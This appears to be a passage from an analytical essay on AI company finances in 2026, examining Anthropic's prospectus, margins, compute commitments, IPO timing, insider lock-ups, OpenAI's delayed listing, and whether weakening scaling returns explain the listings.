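Business results are an even less direct measure of model ability. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This figure counts companies, so it wouldn't change if one company's gain grew from 1% of profit to 10%. Most of those companies had also had little time to use a model as strong as Fable 5, which had been on general sale for only a few weeks. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* in 2024 that the link between better models and economic effects is extremely weak, because product development and adoption hold the effects back. If they are right, we would expect the share to stay flat whether models were improving quickly or not at all.

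Company spending on AI has grown much faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 he covered. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up partly because Anthropic became a larger share of it. This growth is consistent with McKinsey's survey if a minority of customers, especially software companies, are buying far more while most of the others have yet to see a return.

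## What Anthropic's prospectus shows about the cost of serving and improving models

Customers' growing spending on AI doesn't show whether AI companies profit from it, since every answer takes compute to produce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) described a "structural margin problem" in which the more customers an AI company wins, the more it spends on compute to serve them. If this is right, the extra inference behind recent gains could use up the revenue those gains bring in.

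Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to test the claim at one company. A prospectus, or S-1, is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, with results through June, and an amended version on November 2, with results through September.

### Where the compute goes

Anthropic uses one pool of chips for all its work, and its accounts divide the cost by purpose. "Cost of revenue" is the cost of inference for paying customers. Research and development (R&D) covers training, experiments and the staff's own use of Claude, along with costs such as salaries. Sales and marketing includes the cut that cloud platforms and other partners take for reselling Claude. The table shows the split that Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*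 estimated from the filing.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
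| Revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |

Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use.

Axios was right that more customers meant more spending on compute, but the cost of serving them grew only 2.3-fold over the year, while Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold. After paying for customers' inference, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

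Tom's Hardware suggests that a chip shortage held serving costs down, since Anthropic says its customers wanted more compute than it had. But a shortage also limits sales, so it would raise the margin only if it let Anthropic avoid discounts or reserve its chips for the highest-paying customers, which may well have happened.

The 85% also depends on how Anthropic splits the cost of shared chips between research and serving, and it doesn't disclose its method. If $1 billion of the compute counted as research was actually used for serving, the share left after serving costs would be 79%. That is still far above 12%, so the increase is much more certain than the exact figure.

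If Anthropic's average margin applied to the $3.76 tasks that Artificial Analysis ran on Fable 5.1, each task would cost the company about 55 cents to serve. Much of what customers pay for inference is therefore above the cost of serving it, and goes towards resellers' fees and training the next model.

### What the 85% leaves out

Partner fees and marketing would lower the 85% to 66%, according to Tom's Hardware. Free use would lower it by at most another 4 points, if the 66% doesn't already account for free use.

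The largest cost missing from Anthropic's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells) is model development. Software companies also exclude development, but they can often sell a finished product for years. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, a newsletter review by a finance writer, points out that Anthropic has to replace its models constantly, so some of its R&D is a cost of keeping its existing revenue. Counting half of R&D as a cost of revenue, an arbitrary share chosen for illustration, would reduce the first-half margin to 55.5%. Counting all of it would reduce the margin to about 26%, before partner fees.

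Those percentages imply R&D costs of about $9.7 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, attributes that whole amount to computing and infrastructure for R&D, but that can't be right, because Anthropic's entire compute bill was $8.95 billion.

In the first half of 2026, serving the current models was very profitable, but developing the next ones used up nearly all of the profit.

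### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, meaning the business cost that much more to run than it earned in revenue. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, which also includes items that have little to do with selling AI, mainly a $72.4 billion accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments.

A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can convert the loan into ten shares worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $50, the note is worth $500. The company must then record a loss of $400, although it has paid nothing and its business may be doing very well. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in their New York Times report on the filing that this happened to Anthropic on a huge scale, because its valuation soared after backers such as Amazon and Google had lent it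 billions in this form. Existing shareholders do bear a cost, because they own a smaller fraction of the company once the notes convert.

The remaining $7.7 billion or so also came from outside the company's operations, which brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, as OnlyCFO reports. thezvi considers the cash position the most striking new fact in the filing. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments.

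The same charge explains most of the third quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion. The operating result is more informative. It went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, Anthropic's first, to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at a much higher price than under its long contracts, and took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made a third-quarter operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

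### Revenue from models under six months old

Models that Anthropic released in the six months to September 30 brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, or at least $13.6 billion. If about 66% of that was left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, as in the first half of the year, these models earned about $9 billion in one quarter, almost as much as the company spent on R&D in the whole first half. The comparison is rough, because some of the work on these models came earlier and some of the first half's R&D was for later ones. Still, it suggests that a model with a short life can pay for itself if customers switch to it quickly.

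The 80% figure doesn't show that customers would have stopped paying without the new models. Every Opus model from 4.5 to 5 had the same token price, so most customers had little reason to stay on an old one. A company that moves to Opus 5 because it is available, and barely notices a difference, adds as much to the 80% as a company that couldn't do its work with earlier models.

If only Anthropic's models stopped improving as fast, its customers could move to a rival, most of them quickly. If every company slowed at once, customers would have no better model to move to, and Anthropic could cut R&D, its largest expense. But cheaper models would then catch up. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind, and because Anthropic's serving costs are 15 cents per dollar of revenue, competitors would have a lot of room to undercut its prices. Anthropic therefore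 has to keep paying for R&D to stay ahead and protect its margin.

For now, many customers pay extra for the leading models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, the share of text traffic going to open models rose from 13% in April to over half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent there, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The figures cover one platform, but they are good evidence that some buyers think the leading models are enough better than the cheap ones to justify paying much more. They also show that a large and growing amount of work doesn't need the leading models.

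### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months in advance, and many of its contracts run for years. Published totals for these commitments range from $417 billion to $807 billion, and the company later gave a figure of $895.4 billion.

The totals differ mainly because the October filing left its total blank, so journalists added up the contracts themselves and disagreed about which to count. The table shows the amounts Tom's Hardware collected, grouped by how firmly Anthropic is committed to each.

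| How firm the commitment is | Suppliers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic owes the money unless the supplier defaults or fails to deliver | Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft | about $431 billion |
| Anthropic can leave if the supplier misses certain targets | Nscale, Lambda | about $86 billion |
| Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion |
| Estimated or planned purchases with no fixed amount | Google chips delivered from 2028, AMD | $145–170 billion |

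The four rows total between $782 billion and $807 billion. The New York Times and MarketWatch also arrived at $807 billion. Yeni Şafak's $417 billion, which is close to the first row, is a minimum that leaves out contracts Anthropic can cancel or has only planned. Kahn counts at least $475 billion for cloud computing alone and up to $750 billion with leased chips. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that a Reuters figure of $518 billion came from an earlier, confidential draft of the prospectus.

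The $895.4 billion in the amended filing is the best single number, but it isn't simply an update of the $807 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, it excludes the planned purchases in the last row. It includes short-term contracts, leases that haven't started yet and agreements signed after September. The first three rows total about $640 billion, so the $895.4 billion must include at least $250 billion of other deals.

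*Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, reports that $69.8 billion of the total falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion before 2031. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover the first year's payments twice.

The compute payments due after the first 12 months will be harder to cover. They total about $378 billion over three and a quarter years, or $116 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent the equivalent of about $39 billion a year on compute and had revenue equivalent to about $68 billion a year, or $1.72 for each dollar of compute. To keep that ratio while spending $116 billion a year, it would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, three times the current level. At the third quarter's growth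 rate of 47%, it would reach that level in three quarters. At 10% a quarter, which would be excellent for an ordinary company, it would take almost three years.

This fits the conclusion of Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that the commitments pay off only if annual revenue reaches the hundreds of billions.

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to spend. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage, and many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue still to earn, about one dollar for every 65 it has committed to spend. The company is trying to narrow the gap by offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign for several years.

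### Slower growth and lower prices

Anthropic's amended filing reports revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, compared with the 145% and 45% in earlier press reports. Growth also slowed in dollars, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

Lower prices explain little of the slowdown in Anthropic's growth. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Adding that back would raise the third quarter's growth from 47% to 52%.

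Understanding AI suggests that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, may be approaching saturation. thezvi instead blames a poor run of models. Customers disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, some objected to Fable's data retention rules, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute is evidence against saturation, because Anthropic would have little reason to pay extra to add capacity quickly if demand were saturated. If thezvi is right, the slowdown shows that customers react quickly when a new model is only a small improvement.

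Sacra estimates that annualised revenue rose about 23% in three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. Growth would then have slowed again, but it would still be far above the 10% a quarter at which the commitments become a serious problem.

The price cuts may matter more from now on because they are recent. OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July, and Anthropic lowered the Opus price by 20% in September. Anthropic says it reduced the cost of typical tasks with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 while preserving its margins, which would mean that its serving costs fell about as much as its prices. If serving costs fall less than prices, a company has to sell more to make up the difference. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* thinks Anthropic can make up for falling prices if usage grows faster than the price per token declines.

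Anthropic's first-half figures show that a price war could leave it unable to pay for research out of revenue even while serving customers stayed profitable. If it had halved all its prices and sold exactly as much, it would still have kept 71% of its revenue after serving costs. But its revenue would have been $8.1 billion, less than its $8.95 billion compute bill.

### Whether AI has diseconomies of scale

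Jason Bloomberg, in SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic's prospectus* (2026), argues that the prospectus omits a risk that could sink the company: diseconomies of scale, in which the average cost per unit of output rises as a business grows. Software's average cost falls with growth because an extra copy costs almost nothing. Cloud companies have to buy physical servers, but their cost per unit also fell as they deployed more. Bloomberg thinks people wrongly assume that AI will follow the same path.

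Anthropic's results for the year to June 2026 contradict him. Serving costs fell from 88 cents to 15 cents per dollar of revenue while revenue grew 14-fold. R&D spending grew about fivefold, so it also fell as a share of revenue.

The cost of producing a token almost certainly fell. A dollar of revenue isn't a unit of output, so the cost per token could have risen if Anthropic had raised its prices even faster, but prices per token would have had to rise nearly sixfold. The Opus price fell by two thirds in late 2025, and even a customer who moved from a Sonnet model at $15 per million output tokens to Fable 5 at $50 would pay only 3.3 times as much per token.

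The third quarter looks better for Bloomberg. The table shows compute spending for each quarter of 2026. The first two figures follow from Anthropic's first-half total and its reported $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Compute per dollar of revenue | Compute per additional dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | – |
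| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | 32 cents |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | 80 cents |

Anthropic's compute costs rose by 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue in the third quarter, compared with 32 cents in the second. If that continued, the average compute cost per dollar of revenue would keep rising towards 80 cents, which is how diseconomies of scale would appear in the accounts.

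The price of short-term compute could explain the whole change. Anthropic says only that it costs "significantly more" than compute under long contracts. If it costs about 50% more, buying the same capacity under long contracts would have saved $1.7 billion and kept compute spending at 48 cents per dollar of revenue. This calculation ignores any short-term compute in the second quarter, so the premium might need to be somewhat higher to explain the whole change. If so, spending per dollar of revenue rose because Anthropic grew faster than it had planned, not because of its size.

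Anthropic expects its use of short-term compute to keep increasing in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. It plans to replace that compute with cheaper capacity from its own dedicated infrastructure. But it starts paying for the new capacity when the chips arrive, so it risks paying for chips that customers aren't ready to use. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects Anthropic to return to profit for a quarter or two and then slip back into losses.

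Bloomberg's argument would be stronger if it were about research. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) calculates that this spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about fourfold a year. If each improvement costs more than the last and customers won't pay more for it, costs will eventually outgrow revenue. Up to September 2026, however, revenue was growing faster. Third-quarter compute spending was almost five times as high as a year earlier, and revenue was 12 times as high. Testing the argument would require a period of slow revenue growth, which Anthropic hasn't had.

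### What OpenAI's costs show

Much less is public about OpenAI. The journalist Ed Zitron revealed its audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. About 81% of its cost of revenue, and close to half of all its costs, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

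These figures don't separate inference from training, so they don't show how much OpenAI spent on inference. The payments to Microsoft total a little under $17 billion, which is at most a loose upper limit on what OpenAI paid Microsoft for inference.

Anthropic spent about $3.04 for every dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, but only $1.04 in the same months of 2026. OpenAI spent $2.60 per dollar of revenue in 2025. Because Anthropic's ratio fell so far in a year, OpenAI's 2025 ratio is weak evidence that its costs will keep exceeding its revenue.

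The two businesses also differ in how much free use they support. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and OpenAI has begun showing advertisements to those on its free and cheapest plans. Free answers use compute and bring in little or no money, so OpenAI could have the margin problem that Axios described even if its paying customers are as profitable as Anthropic's. Free use took at most 7% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so its accounts are a poor guide to the cost of running a free service for a billion people.

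## Whether weakening returns explain the AI company IPOs

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic was serving its paying customers at a large profit and spending most of that profit on its next models. In June it took the first step towards an IPO, and OpenAI followed a week later. Some commentators concluded that the companies had seen the gains from scaling fade and wanted to sell shares before investors noticed. Others attributed the moves to the companies' large expenses, the risk of a stock market fall, or early investors' wish to cash out.

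### From filing to listing

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares on a stock exchange for the first time. US rules let a company submit a draft prospectus to the regulator confidentially, without committing to an IPO. When Anthropic announced that it had submitted a draft, it said only that it now had "the option to go public".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1 | Anthropic announces its confidential filing |
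| June 8 | OpenAI announces its own |
| June 12 | SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, starts trading |
| September 15 | Fortune publishes an interview in which Sam Altman rules out a 2026 listing for OpenAI |
| October 26 | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| November 2 | Anthropic adds its third-quarter results |
| November 19 | Anthropic starts trading on the Nasdaq exchange |

OpenAI sounded hesitant about going public from the start. It announced its filing because it expected the news to leak, and added that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). SpaceX's listing is weak evidence about AI either way, because the company already had a successful rocket business.

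Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78. According to Anthropic (2026), the banks also used their whole option to buy extra shares, which took the total to 1.127 billion shares, or $93.5 billion. Separately, Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private placement. Libnanews' *Anthropic expects 104.8 billion net of two operations* reports that $10 billion of this came from Google, $10 billion from Nvidia and $2.5 billion from AMD, all of which supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity.

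### Four explanations and what they predict

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, attributed the listings to cost. Three days after the filing, she told a Bloomberg conference that training and serving models takes a lot of money up front, and guessed that frontier companies "are just going to need access to capital" (PYMNTS, *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market*, 2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had made a similar case in April, when she called public markets "much bigger than the private markets" and said she thought regulatory scrutiny would give the company credibility.

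Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, put more weight on competition for investors' money. He thought OpenAI feared that public investors' money would run out, because SpaceX and Anthropic were ahead of it in line to go public and listed giants such as Google could sell tens of billions of dollars of new shares. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI files for IPO*, which quotes him, adds that the market looked fragile after the Nasdaq fell more than 4% in one day the previous week. Verdict quotes Kat Liu of the research firm IPOX, who thought Anthropic was right to file "while the window remains favourable".

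Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, has a more cynical explanation. He sees the listings as a way for early investors to hand years of accumulated risk to the public, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Is Running Out of Time*. Alberto doesn't believe this was the plan, but thinks it will be the effect.

The last explanation for the IPOs is about the models. Alberto argues that the companies have to list while people still believe transformative AI is close, because customers see no clear link between what they spend on AI and what they get back. Chakravorti (2026), in *The short seller’s argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants*, says cheaper open models do just as well, and calls the listings a race to sell a story before the numbers catch up with it. The Business Times' *Anthropic’s IPO dreams may be eclipsed by the cloud* (2026) makes the milder argument that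 power is moving to the cloud companies that distribute the models, because models are increasingly expensive to build while the price of using them falls.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The companies need more capital than private investors can supply | Nearly all the money goes to the company, which spends it on compute |
| The market window may close | Companies list even with plenty of cash, and the last in the queue hurries |
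| Insiders are passing on risk | Early holders sell a lot, as soon as they can |
| Models are levelling off, or cheaper ones are matching them | New models improve more slowly or lose their price advantage, and companies list before this shows |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A company might go public to pay for compute and choose the timing based on market conditions.

### Why a filing reveals so little

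An AI company's IPO filing is good evidence that its next model will cost more than its last one, but the company would file whether it expected a large improvement or a small one. Suppose it has $10 billion and its next model will cost $25 billion. It needs to raise $15 billion whether it expects the model to earn $100 billion or $30 billion, because either would be a profit. It might even raise the money for a model that would earn less than it cost, if its customers would otherwise leave for a rival.

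The same point can be put in terms of probabilities. Take an investor who thinks there is a 30% chance that the gains from scaling are fading. Both kinds of company face the same bills, so the investor guesses that a company with fading gains would file with a probability of 90% and one with strong gains with a probability of 80%. After seeing a filing, the investor should put the chance of fading gains at

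$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 33\%$$

which is hardly different from 30%.

Evidence is more useful when the two kinds of company would behave differently. Suppose a founder sells half of their shares, and the investor thinks the chance of this is 20% at a company with fading gains and 2% at one with a much better model on the way. The same calculation then gives an 81% chance that the company's gains are fading. So what Anthropic's insiders did with their shares and what its unreleased models could do matter much more than its IPO filing.

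### Whether Anthropic needed the money

Anthropic wasn't short of cash. At the end of June it held about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised since its founding. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites a SemiAnalysis calculation that the company had used up only $9.4 billion in total.

Anthropic's future compute bills are much larger. If it paid them at an even pace from the cash and credit it had at the end of September, without using revenue, the money would last until about the middle of 2028. The IPO and the private placement brought in about $117 billion after costs, enough for roughly one more year. Revenue will cover a large part of the bills, so the money will last longer than that, but Anthropic clearly raised it for the end of the decade, not for 2026.

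Daniela Amodei's explanation therefore fits the size of the commitments but not the urgency of the listing. Private investors might also have been able to supply the money. OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in March, slightly more than Anthropic raised from its IPO, the largest on record, and the private placement combined. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told Marketplace that OpenAI has also raised money from large technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds (*OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*, 2026).

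The better argument for listing is that a listed company can raise money again by selling more shares at a known price within days. Friar described an IPO to her staff as "another fundraise". Anthropic needs several sums of this size before 2031 unless its revenue grows very quickly. A listed company can also borrow more easily, because lenders can see its accounts and the value of its shares. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, which cautious investors require.

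In its final prospectus, Anthropic set aside about $4.3 billion for taxes due when staff receive shares. It listed operating expenses, computing capacity, infrastructure and hiring as uses for the rest of the money but gave no amount for any of them, Libnanews reports. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much will go to training and how much to serving customers, the split that would be most informative about what Anthropic expects from scaling.

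### Who sold and who has to wait

If Hartnett were right, the early investors should have sold heavily, but they sold nothing in the offering itself. Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares, about 2% of the shares in the offering, according to Anthropic (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders sold 3.38 million shares, which accounts for the full 23.6 million. Each founder received about $280 million for less than 2% of their holding, and kept a stake worth more than $18 billion according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Freedom Bunker also relays a Wall Street Journal report that three of Anthropic's early venture capital backers, Bessemer, Menlo and Accel, planned to buy more shares in the offering.

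The offering is only the first chance to sell, though. Companies that go public usually make insiders agree to a lock-up, a period in which they can't sell. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists them from the prospectus:

- up to 316 million shares on the first day of trading
- about 1.6 billion in total by the 76th day, in early February 2027
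- up to 1.7 billion more just after the company reports its annual results
- up to 3 billion more after the next quarter's results, or after 180 days if that comes sooner

Holders may sell 1.6 billion shares by early February, about 40% more than the public bought in the IPO. This schedule is more generous than a conventional six-month lock-up, so Hartnett's explanation has yet to be properly tested. Even heavy selling in February would be ambiguous, because employees with almost all their savings in one company have good reason to sell some of their shares whatever the next model is like.

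The founders' terms are more informative. They can't sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Two of them, Kaplan and McCandlish, know the company's unreleased models as well as anyone. If they had expected the next year's models to disappoint, a year's lock-up would have been a bad deal for them, since the disappointment would show before they could sell. The lock-up doesn't prove they were confident, because new investors would probably have refused to buy if the founders had been free to sell. But the founders have kept about 98% of their stakes through the period in which a slowdown would become public.

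Selling rules also limit how much ordinary employees can trade on inside knowledge. After two early chances to sell, they have to set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many have to wait 60 days before the sale goes through, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. This keeps them from selling right after learning, for example, that a training run has gone badly.

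### OpenAI's decision to wait

OpenAI is the best test of the claim that AI companies were rushing to sell shares before investors learned that returns from scaling were weakening, because its finances gave it more reason to rush. It had an operating loss of about $21 billion in 2025 and doesn't expect a profit before 2030. When it filed to go public, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said it had few other sources for the capital it needed.

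*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI was considering a delay because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or possibly sooner if business went well. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO, citing safety. He said it was unacceptable to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade, and that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and on how the industry and governments could work together.

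Altman's reason may be sincere, but it can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI was already thinking about a delay in June. Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger (2026) are openly sceptical of his reason in *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever*. They also report that OpenAI could wait because its annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion and it was in early talks to raise at least $30 billion privately at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion when it filed.

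OpenAI's delay until 2027 doesn't fit several of these explanations well. Luria's reasoning implied that OpenAI, as the last company in line, should hurry to list, but it postponed its listing. Its need for capital didn't force it to list either, because private investors were still willing to fund it despite its very large losses. If OpenAI's managers had believed that their models were about to level off, waiting would have been a strange choice, because the public would have had another year to find out.

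A sceptic could fairly reply to the last point that OpenAI had found private buyers at a better price and didn't need public investors. But that would mean investors with access to the company's accounts weren't behaving as if its progress had stalled. Those investors could be wrong, since they had seen the models OpenAI had released, and perhaps some it hadn't, but not the ones it would build with their money.

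### The best case for levelling off

The most persuasive version of the argument is that Anthropic chose to sell more than $90 billion of shares when it had enough cash for at least a year and a half of compute bills. A company that needs money immediately has to sell shares whatever they are worth. But managers know about a company's prospects months before the public does, so a company that sells before it needs to may be doing so because it doesn't expect a better price later.

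The timing also fits. Anthropic filed in the middle of its best quarter, and its growth slowed sharply in the next one. In October investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed some financial details at an event, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). Big customers were also watching their spending. Alberto reports that Microsoft was cancelling licences for Claude Code in favour of an internal tool, that Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month per AI coding tool, and that Starbucks was withdrawing an AI tool after nine months because it was unreliable. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its growth rate "may not be sustainable".

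Some of these facts are weaker evidence than they seem. Companies put warnings about growth into nearly every prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. Uber's limit of $18,000 a year for each employee and tool is high enough to suggest that the company finds the tools useful. Microsoft sells AI tools that compete with Claude Code, so it has a commercial reason to favor its own.

The timing is a bigger problem for the argument. Anthropic had planned to list in October, when its prospectus would have shown results only up to June. It listed in November, after reporting its third-quarter slowdown and operating loss. A company hoping to sell before investors noticed slower growth would have tried to keep the October date. Investors knew about the slowdown when they ordered shares, and they still paid $83 a share, 41% more than private investors had paid in May, by Freedom Bunker's calculation.

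### What the models show

The argument also requires that Anthropic's managers expected gains to slow. While Anthropic was preparing its prospectus, METR, an outside organization, studied the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Although Anthropic redacted parts of it, METR's report is the closest available evidence of the private information insiders would have acted on, and it contradicts the claim that they were acting on bad news about the models.

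The prospectus supports the same conclusion. In its November amendment, Anthropic warned that its AI "may imminently" be speeding up its own research enough to meet the company's definition of dramatic acceleration, as Rijo reports. The warning could also serve as marketing, and the word "may" makes it a weak claim. The company's commitment to Google's cloud is stronger evidence. It rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first and second versions of the prospectus. Managers who expected scaling to stop being worth the money would have been trying to reduce such commitments, although part of the capacity will serve customers and would be useful even if the models never improved again.

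OpenAI's record in 2026 makes it even harder to argue that progress in ability has slowed. Its pretraining loss fell faster than at any time since GPT-3.5. Weeks after Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, the company published hundreds of new mathematical results from an unreleased model.

The case that cheaper models are catching up is much stronger. Models can improve quickly while each one keeps its advantage only briefly, as Fable 5.1 did before the cheaper Opus 5.5 caught up with it. An owner who expected each new lead to earn less than the last would have good reason to sell shares early, even if the models were improving faster than ever.

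Up to the listing, though, Anthropic's accounts showed little sign that cheap models were eroding its prices. It kept a high margin on serving customers, and models less than six months old brought in most of its revenue. The price cuts of the late summer and autumn are too recent to have affected those figures much. If cheap models are eroding Anthropic's prices, its results for the first half of 2027 should show it. A fall in the share of customers who pay for the most expensive tier would also be evidence. For now, price erosion is a plausible motive for selling early, but nobody has shown that it was the actual one.

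Amodei's and Liu's explanations together account for most of what happened. Anthropic needs several hundred billion dollars over the next few years, and in 2026 investors were willing to supply a large part of it. Its managers could reasonably fear that investors would become less willing. SoftBank's data centre company SB Energy and the ring maker Oura had both postponed their listings, according to Dotan and colleagues, and eight of the year's ten largest US listings were trading below their offer price the day before Anthropic's debut, according to Gulf News. Raising the money while it is available makes sense whether the next model is a large improvement or a small one.

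### How the shares have traded

The share price has moved a great deal in a short time.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic share price |
|---|---|
| November 18 | $83.00 (offer price) |
| November 19 | opened at $111.50, reached $115.10, closed at $97.17 |
| November 20 | around $86 |
| November 25 | low of $73.85 |
| November 30 | closed at $106.45 |
| December 3 | record of $122.18 |

Most of the prices come from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* and finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). The November 20 price comes from Nolan's *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (2026). SpaceX's share price swung even more, from $135 at listing to $225.64 in its third session and back down to $137.92 at the close on November 30.

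Anthropic's shares rose 65% between November 25 and December 3, adding more than $600 billion to the company's value. Nothing that happened to its models in those eight days could justify such a change. finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026) links the rebound to Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left in November and returned on November 23. AI shares generally fell while he was away and recovered afterwards. This explanation fits the timing only loosely, since Anthropic's shares reached their low two days after his return.

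Only about 6% of the company trades freely, according to Gulf News, so modest buying or selling can move the price a long way. The price will also react to each stage of the lock-up, as employees get the chance to sell.

Even in a calm and well-informed market, share prices couldn't settle whether scaling still yields qualitative gains, because they reflect expected profits, which depend on more than model quality. If every company's models stopped improving and Anthropic could halve the $9.7 billion it spends on research every six months without losing customers or cutting prices, it would earn almost $5 billion more in each six-month period, and its shares might well go up. If progress sped up instead and a rival got to the next model first, Anthropic's shares could fall sharply.
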